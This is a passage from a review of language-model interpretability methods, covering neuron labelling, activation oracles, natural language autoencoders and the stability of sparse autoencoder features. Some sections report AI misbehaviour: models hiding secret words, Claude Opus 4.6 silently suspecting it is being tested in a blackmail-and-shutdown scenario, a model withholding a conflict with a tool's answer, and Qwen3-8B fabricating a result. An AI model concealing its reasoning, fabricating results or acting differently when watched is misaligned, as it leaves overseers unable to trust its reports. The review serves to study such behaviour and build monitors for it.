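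But the test covers only strong activations, and a good result does not show that the description is right about the neuron's *effect*. The simulation supplies only the activation, and the effect comes from the neuron's own output vector. If a description predicted exactly when the "John" neuron fires, the simulation would restore "John" even if the description did not mention the name.

Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, because a merely plausible description would be unlikely to produce such texts. It doesn't show that the description is complete, since even a text that did this for the Colorado neuron, by being full of references to Colorado, could fail to reveal the neuron's rare response to tornadoes.

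### What each approach costs and catches

Labelling from activating text takes a lot of computation at the start, but one run over the corpus covers every component. VocabProj doesn't use a corpus. For each component, it needs only one matrix multiplication and a short request to the explainer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say TokenChange also takes little compute, which is true for a few components. But it has to run 1,024 tokens separately for each component, so a dictionary of 262,000 latents would take about 270 million tokens, 27 times the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used.

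Agents are the most expensive. At InterpAgent's 0.6 cents per latent, labelling the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $200,000, compared with $30,000 for one-shot labels. That price is for a small model, and GPT-4o mini gained the least from revising its labels. Agents therefore make more sense for components that someone already has a reason to study.

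The approaches also catch different mistakes:

| Problem | Activating text | Effect on output | New test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label omits the word a component promotes, such as "John" | Often missed | Usually caught | Often missed |
| The label is too broad, such as "n't" for "can't" | Caught only with similar inactive passages | Often missed | Usually caught |
| The label describes the surroundings, such as a bird on a branch | Often missed | Sometimes caught | Caught if a test separates the two |
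| No text in the collection activates the component | No label possible | Label possible | Testable once someone has a hypothesis |

An agent can therefore run many experiments and still miss what a component does. SAGE writes new inputs but measures only the component's activation, and InterpAgent's optional steering test does not count towards its ranking by default. Shone and Dunlap give their agent more information when it selects neurons for safety tasks: the activating passages, the automatic descriptions and the J-lens readings of what each neuron writes.

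## Fourth view: translate whole activations into text, without an inventory of parts

The methods so far split a model into components and label each one, but a person still has to put the labels together to understand a single activation. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs have up to 300 latents active on an average token, so the result is a list of up to 300 labels, each with a strength. For example, the list might include latents for Russian, for English and for a chatbot's user. A sentence can easily make clear whether the user is a Russian writing in English or an English speaker asking about Russian, but the list doesn't show this unless the dictionary happens to have a latent for the combination.

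A dictionary also cannot describe concepts it lacks, such as the London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no latent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of SAEs and attribution graphs.

Alternatively, a language model can translate the whole activation into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English.

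### Asking a model to read an activation

Language models can do some of this without being trained for it. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used a model's ability to repeat or summarise a message. They recorded an activation while the model processed some text. They then gave the model a second prompt containing a placeholder and the request "Please repeat the previous message", and inserted the recorded activation at the placeholder's position in an early layer. The model responded as though the activation were the message.

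The model may also add details that the activation doesn't represent. If an activation represents only Mount Everest, the model might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much more probable it is with the activation inserted than without it. In an invented example, inserting the activation raises the probability of "Everest" from 0.001 to 0.6, so that word probably comes from the activation. The probability of "attraction" after "popular tourist" is 0.8 with or without the activation, so that word comes from the model's general tendency to continue the phrase that way.

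Gandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized the same idea in *Patchscopes*, where the second prompt can be any request and a different model can read the activation. They followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through a model's layers. Descriptions from the early layers were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and only the ones after that were about Alexander.

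A model that hasn't been trained for this task gives unreliable answers, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in this position. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained a model to answer questions about activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another language model wrote the training data. It wrote instructions that would put a known property into the activations, such as telling a chatbot to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. It also wrote questions and answers about that property, and the model being trained learned to answer the questions from the activations.

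Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a wider range of training questions. An activation oracle receives one or more activations and a question in plain language. For each activation v, the researchers add a vector to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so activations from any layer have a similar influence. The oracle was trained on about a million examples from three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review was positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that the activations came from.

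Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles' training had included no activations from models with secrets, so the test measured whether they could handle something new. The researchers also gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The oracle's answer pointed to risky finance, although the prompt was innocuous.

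The trained methods all need questions with known answers, but researchers mostly want to learn things about an activation that they can't look up. Training an oracle to predict nearby tokens avoids the shortage of known answers, because any text supplies them, but the oracle also learns to recover the text instead of describing what the model has computed from it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this text recovery. It also reports that oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that oracles confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reduced both problems modestly with better training data.

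### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a method that needs no questions or known answers. The method is based on the assumption that a good description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model (the model under study).

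The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation, scaled to a fixed length, replaces the embedding of a special token in that prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, totaling less than about 500 tokens. It does not receive the text that the target model was processing.

The *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. It has only the target model's layers up to the one the original activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

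Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries are educated guesses. The team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases. A later section covers experiments that altered the warm start.

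The next stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each into a guess at the activation. If four guesses have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.35, so training makes descriptions like the first two more likely and descriptions like the last two less likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns by ordinary training to make better guesses from the same descriptions.

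Minimising the reconstruction error doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved. The team therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from a reference model's choice of words, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning.

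### What the reconstruction score measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The variance is the error that results from always guessing the average activation. If this variance is 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount.

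These scores are in the same range as the 65% or more that Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained in Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it's surprising that a few hundred words of English can do about as well as a dictionary of millions of directions.

FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information the researchers knew from the context. Within a single training run, scores on these tests tended to rise with FVE, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%.

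Further training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and found that all their test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model was solving a mathematics problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may contribute little to reconstruction, so other content replaces it.

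Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. His version, for Qwen3-8B, starts from LatentQA questions and token prediction instead of summaries by Claude, and limits descriptions to 128 tokens. It reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the original and reconstructed activations. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The variance of such vectors is at most 1, so the FVE would be no higher than about 0.6.

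Chalnev is less enthusiastic about his results than Anthropic's team is about theirs. For a token in a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, his verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. This had the right structure but the wrong details, and he concludes that the training mostly rewards guessing the surrounding text. He also points out that once a verbalizer has guessed the text, it can reason further by itself, so a correct answer in its description may not have been in the activation.

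### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme from Lindsey and colleagues' study of planning in poems. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit several times.

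The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second to get a direction Δ. Subtracting removes whatever errors the two reconstructions share. They then steered the model at the end of the first line:

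h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Overall, the steering worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstructor's version of the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

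The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the steering may have just made "mouse" more likely, without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and steered with the difference at a single token of the instructions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no request for an odd number, so the steering seems to have changed something earlier in the computation than the choice of answer. But the model's behaviour on this prompt is fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

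### Unprompted replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably wasn't the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before it, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

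They then took five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In each conversation, the language of the eventual reply came up repeatedly, well before the model began to use it. Other foreign languages hardly came up at all, so the verbalizer wasn't just mentioning foreign languages a lot.

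The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers guessed that it had learned this from training examples in which the prompt was translated into English but the reply was left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is probably the best demonstration of what NLAs are good for, because it didn't depend on any single description being accurate and it led to a guess that the researchers could check without the NLA. An activation oracle could have confirmed that the model represented the user as Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question can lead an oracle to guess a plausible answer, whereas an NLA receives no such hint. Finding the faulty data does not quite prove that it caused the problem. Proving that would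 require retraining the model without the data.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in simulated situations where it could do harm. These tests can be misleading if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model sometimes mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested, but it can also represent the situation as a test without writing anything about it.

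In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and did not mention being tested, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, as opposed to merely describing a task in a typical test format. Its judgments matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The team counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. Anthropic gives some of the resulting rates:

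| Transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | less than 1% |

The share was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

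Counting a transcript as aware when even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged makes the measure sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text.

Nobody can directly check what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. They steered the model with a direction found by comparing its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards this direction raised the share of transcripts showing awareness of being tested, and steering away from it lowered the share. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice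 chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering result shows that the NLA can detect this concept when it is in the activations. This is weaker than showing that it describes an unsteered model correctly, because steering adds the concept to the activations the verbalizer reads. The rewritten prompts are a more natural test, but a verbalizer that inferred the prompt and itself classified it as benchmark-like would give the same result. This weakness is related to Chalnev's objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbalizer has less opportunity to do this because it reads only one activation at a time.

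On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model wrote about it. The randomly chosen tokens usually fell outside the small part of the reply where the model mentioned a test, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not refer to one. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 26% does not mean that the model suspected a test in 26% of cases.

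The researchers give two reasons not to rely on the easier method of asking the model whether it had been in a test. The question gives the model a chance to work out something it had not considered while replying, and a deceptive model might lie. NLAs have since become a regular part of Anthropic's audits. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs showed Claude Opus 4.8 apparently reasoning about a grader that neither its prompt nor its reply had mentioned.

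### What translation gives up

An NLA produces no list of components, so researchers can search its descriptions for a topic but cannot go through an inventory to check what else the model might represent. The verbalizer is also a large language model, as hard to understand as the target. When it mentions Russian, nobody can tell which part of the activation prompted this, whereas an SAE latent reads one known direction. The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false statements, which a later section examines. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, which a model might be unable to name even if other tools can detect it.

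A description also gives the model's state at one point without showing how the model reached it. In one test, Opus 4.6 correctly worked out a sum as 491, received 492 from a tool that the researchers had rigged, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. To find out how the model came to report its own answer instead of the tool's, the team used attribution graphs, which showed the model attending more strongly to its earlier answer.

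An NLA can also miss information that is clearer in other layers. In six of the models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They therefore trained a version that takes activations from 28 layers at once. It did better on these models and at least about as well as the original on most other tests.

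Running this method takes a lot of computation. At roughly 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. An SAE needs only a little arithmetic per token. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a model more than twice that size in 90 processor-hours, though on a newer type of processor.

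Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With groups of 16 tokens, the 10,000-token conversation needs only 625 descriptions. Averaging preserves whatever the activations have in common and dilutes the rest. When Qwen3-8B made up a result because a tool was broken, signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the made-up passage, so averaging made them easier to find. A secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply, became harder to find as the groups got larger.

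Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

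## Is there one correct set of components?

The four views differ on whether a language model has natural parts. If it does, good enough methods should all find those parts. If it doesn't, each method divides the model in its own way, so someone who searches one list of components for signs of deception cannot assume that another equally good list would contain the same components.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a correct set of components would be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with nothing left out; and atomic, with no component that could be broken into smaller ones. Most of the evidence on these points concerns SAEs, because researchers can train many of them on one model and compare the results.

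### What changes as dictionaries grow

Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that latents tend to split as dictionaries grow. One of their smaller SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three base64 latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This *feature splitting* would do little harm if larger dictionaries only divided the latents of smaller ones, because researchers could merge the pieces.

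Leask and colleagues tested whether that is all that happens. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice.

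They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's squared error was 3.3 on text where this latent is active and 2.7 elsewhere. For the larger SAE, the errors were 2.5 and 2.2. The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete as well as coarse.

Adding latents may never let an SAE capture every feature. Engels (2025) found in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs of different sizes mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. He suspects SAEs systematically miss features that are active too often to suit a sparse dictionary.

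Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. The reward for sparsity explains this, though simple splitting does not. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. Given enough latents, training favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

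Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, which reconstructs the writing directions of another SAE's latents. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. The meta-SAE rebuilt the direction of an Albert Einstein latent from pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

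This is decent evidence that many latents are not atomic. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the writing directions, so the pieces miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A direction for Einstein could also lie close to the one for science because the two are related, even if the model never builds the first from the second.

### The latent that misses "short"

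Absorption, as with the animal latent that stays off for dogs, is a more serious problem than splitting because it makes a good label wrong in unexpected places. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from an activation. They then compared the probes with latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

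One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. This latent's writing direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

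Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore had the effect on this word that the general latent normally has.

Let (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for "short", so that the activation for the word is (1, 1). Two separate latents with a value of 1 each have a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a value of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the single latent gives the SAE a lower loss.

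Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents found all of them. When one feature occurred only in the presence of a second, the SAE merged the two in one latent, and the latent for the second feature failed to fire when both were present. The SAE missed a set of parts that was correct by construction, so absorption is evidence against the method, but it doesn't show that real models lack natural parts.

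It occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The rates depend on cut-offs that the team chose by inspecting examples. For instance, they counted a letter's latent as split if adding another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same cut-off and treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

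### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. If a model has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, changing the seed should only change the order of the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

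An algorithm paired each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize the average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

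The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, but most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly different, so the exact value matters less than it might have. Not all the unmatched latents were meaningless. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

How much SAEs overlap depends on their design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with training time and decreased with dictionary size and the number of active latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs for GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap.

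*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between runs. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. However, the team used smaller dictionaries and a more lenient test, comparing only writing directions.

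Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Among labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings (fragments of words), compared with 11% for stable ones.

Although individual directions changed from run to run, the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space. The triangle from the first section shows how this can happen. Its three vectors are 120 degrees apart, and rotating them by 60 degrees gives a second triangle. Any activation in the plane is exactly a positive combination of at most two vectors from either triangle. But the closest vectors from the two triangles have a cosine similarity of cos 60° = 0.5, so by the usual rule the triangles have no vectors in common. Both triangles span the same plane, and only the choice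 of directions within it is arbitrary.

Training on more text helps SAEs find the same latents, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of latents strictly matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, and with 50 million, 29% did. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

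Ghosh and colleagues also prove that as the data grows, SAEs trained on part of it and SAEs trained on all of it will converge on the same features, under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The two triangles don't meet this condition, and the dispute is over whether real models do.

### Days of the week in a circle

A dictionary of directions also assumes that each feature is a direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need at least two dimensions. Their definition of such features excludes any that can be separated into statistically independent parts, as a location might be into latitude and longitude, and any that are mixtures of parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be.

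Researchers grouped SAE latents with similar writing directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, as did the months and the years of the 20th century. A list with a separate latent for each day would leave out this arrangement, and several other lists would cover the circle about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Bhalla and colleagues that the existence of these alternatives is a reason to expect different runs to produce different latents.

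Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to complete 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. To intervene, they moved the starting day to another position on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average over all the questions. If "Monday" moves to Thursday's position, for example, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

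So the models do get the day from this plane. That doesn't show that they calculate by moving around the circle, since a model could also identify the day and then use ordinary addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites evidence from Feucht and colleagues that Llama does something like this.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifted Monday's position towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it by similar amounts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours,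 while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

They conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. This makes a list of seven latents look better than it did after the 2024 study, though the list still omits the order of the days. Weekdays are also an easy case for a list because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave features that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

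### How well the replies hold up

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. They also order their latents, and according to Gerasimov and colleagues, earlier researchers found that this ordering makes separate runs agree more. But agreement is weak evidence of natural parts if the method forces it. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time, and few researchers would take them for a model's concepts. Researchers also have to choose where each section of a Matryoshka dictionary ends, which affects how general its early latents are.

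A more modest defence is that dictionaries of different sizes, like maps of different scales, suit different purposes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the best for the task. This advice is sensible and fits ordinary splitting well. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", and either level of detail could be useful. The advice fits combined latents less well, because replacing "blue" and "square" with "blue square" divides the concepts differently instead of adding detail. Goodfire objects that larger SAEs describe a model's behaviour at different resolutions without approaching the simplest explanation of how the model works. That objection is compatible with the modest defence, which only requires a dictionary to be useful.

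Neurons are already part of the model and account for everything the MLP layers add to the residual stream, so they are unique and, for those layers, complete. As with principal components, these properties follow from how neurons are defined and don't show that they are the right parts. That depends on whether each neuron has a single function. The answer, like Cammarata's estimate of about 90%, varies with how strong an activation must be to count and, as Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge, with what one treats as a single concept.

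The answer also depends on the text used. Suppose the Colorado neuron is strongly active 97 times for Colorado and three times for tornadoes in a sample of general text, so it clearly responds mainly to Colorado. In a collection of weather reports that mentions Colorado as often but tornadoes 50 times as often, the counts would be 97 and 150, and the neuron would respond mainly to tornadoes.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes this criticism of Goodfire's results. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. These tests matter because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The criticism applies equally to SAEs, which learn their latents from a particular collection of text.

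Parameter decomposition handles splitting better than SAEs do, because its components must add up to the original weights. Suppose the model uses one piece of a matrix, P, for both dogs and cats. Making a full copy for each animal gives 2P, which is too much. If each animal gets half of P instead, both halves must be active for either animal, so splitting doesn't reduce the number of active components. An SAE has no such constraint, so it can build the same direction into any number of latents. This fits VPD's results, in which far fewer components split than with transcoders.

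*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests that the approach could handle multi-dimensional features, since a component can combine several rank-one pieces. But many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, and VPD produced quite different sets from different starting points. Asking which set is correct also assumes that true mechanisms exist outside toy models, as Bushnaq and colleagues note.

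### A test that could settle it

Repeating one method cannot show whether a model has one correct set of components, because the method itself may produce any agreement between runs, and poor training may explain any disagreement. Finding the same components in one model using methods with different assumptions would be much more informative.

There are small signs of this. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, the transcoder latents that best imitated the MLP were close to single neurons. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons that matched Lindsey and colleagues' groups of latents. But Arora and colleagues studied a different model, chose the neurons by hand, and already knew which groups to expect.

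A proper test could start with the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, for which they also trained transcoders. Researchers would match its neurons, latents and subcomponents, then check whether ablating the matched parts changes the same predictions. They would repeat this with other seeds, dictionary sizes and collections of text. They would also need to run the comparison on random directions and on a model with untrained weights, because shared structure in the text alone could produce agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which even SAEs for untrained models produced latents with plausible labels.

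If the parts matched far more often than in these controls, that would be strong evidence that they belong to the model. If several decompositions predicted the effects of new interventions equally well but had few parts in common, it would be better to give up the idea of one correct set. The results from the 96 SAEs suggest that the outcome could be intermediate, with methods agreeing on a core of frequently used parts but, for the rest, only on the region the parts span.

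## Can a description score well and still be false?

A description of a component can be true or false even if the model has no single correct set of components. The usual scores measure how well a description predicts or rebuilds activations, and researchers disagree about how well they indicate whether the description is true. In several experiments, descriptions scored well despite being incomplete, uninformative or almost entirely false.

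### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers called each number a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those in a collection from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those in a collection of novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

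To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns. But a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's vector space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases.

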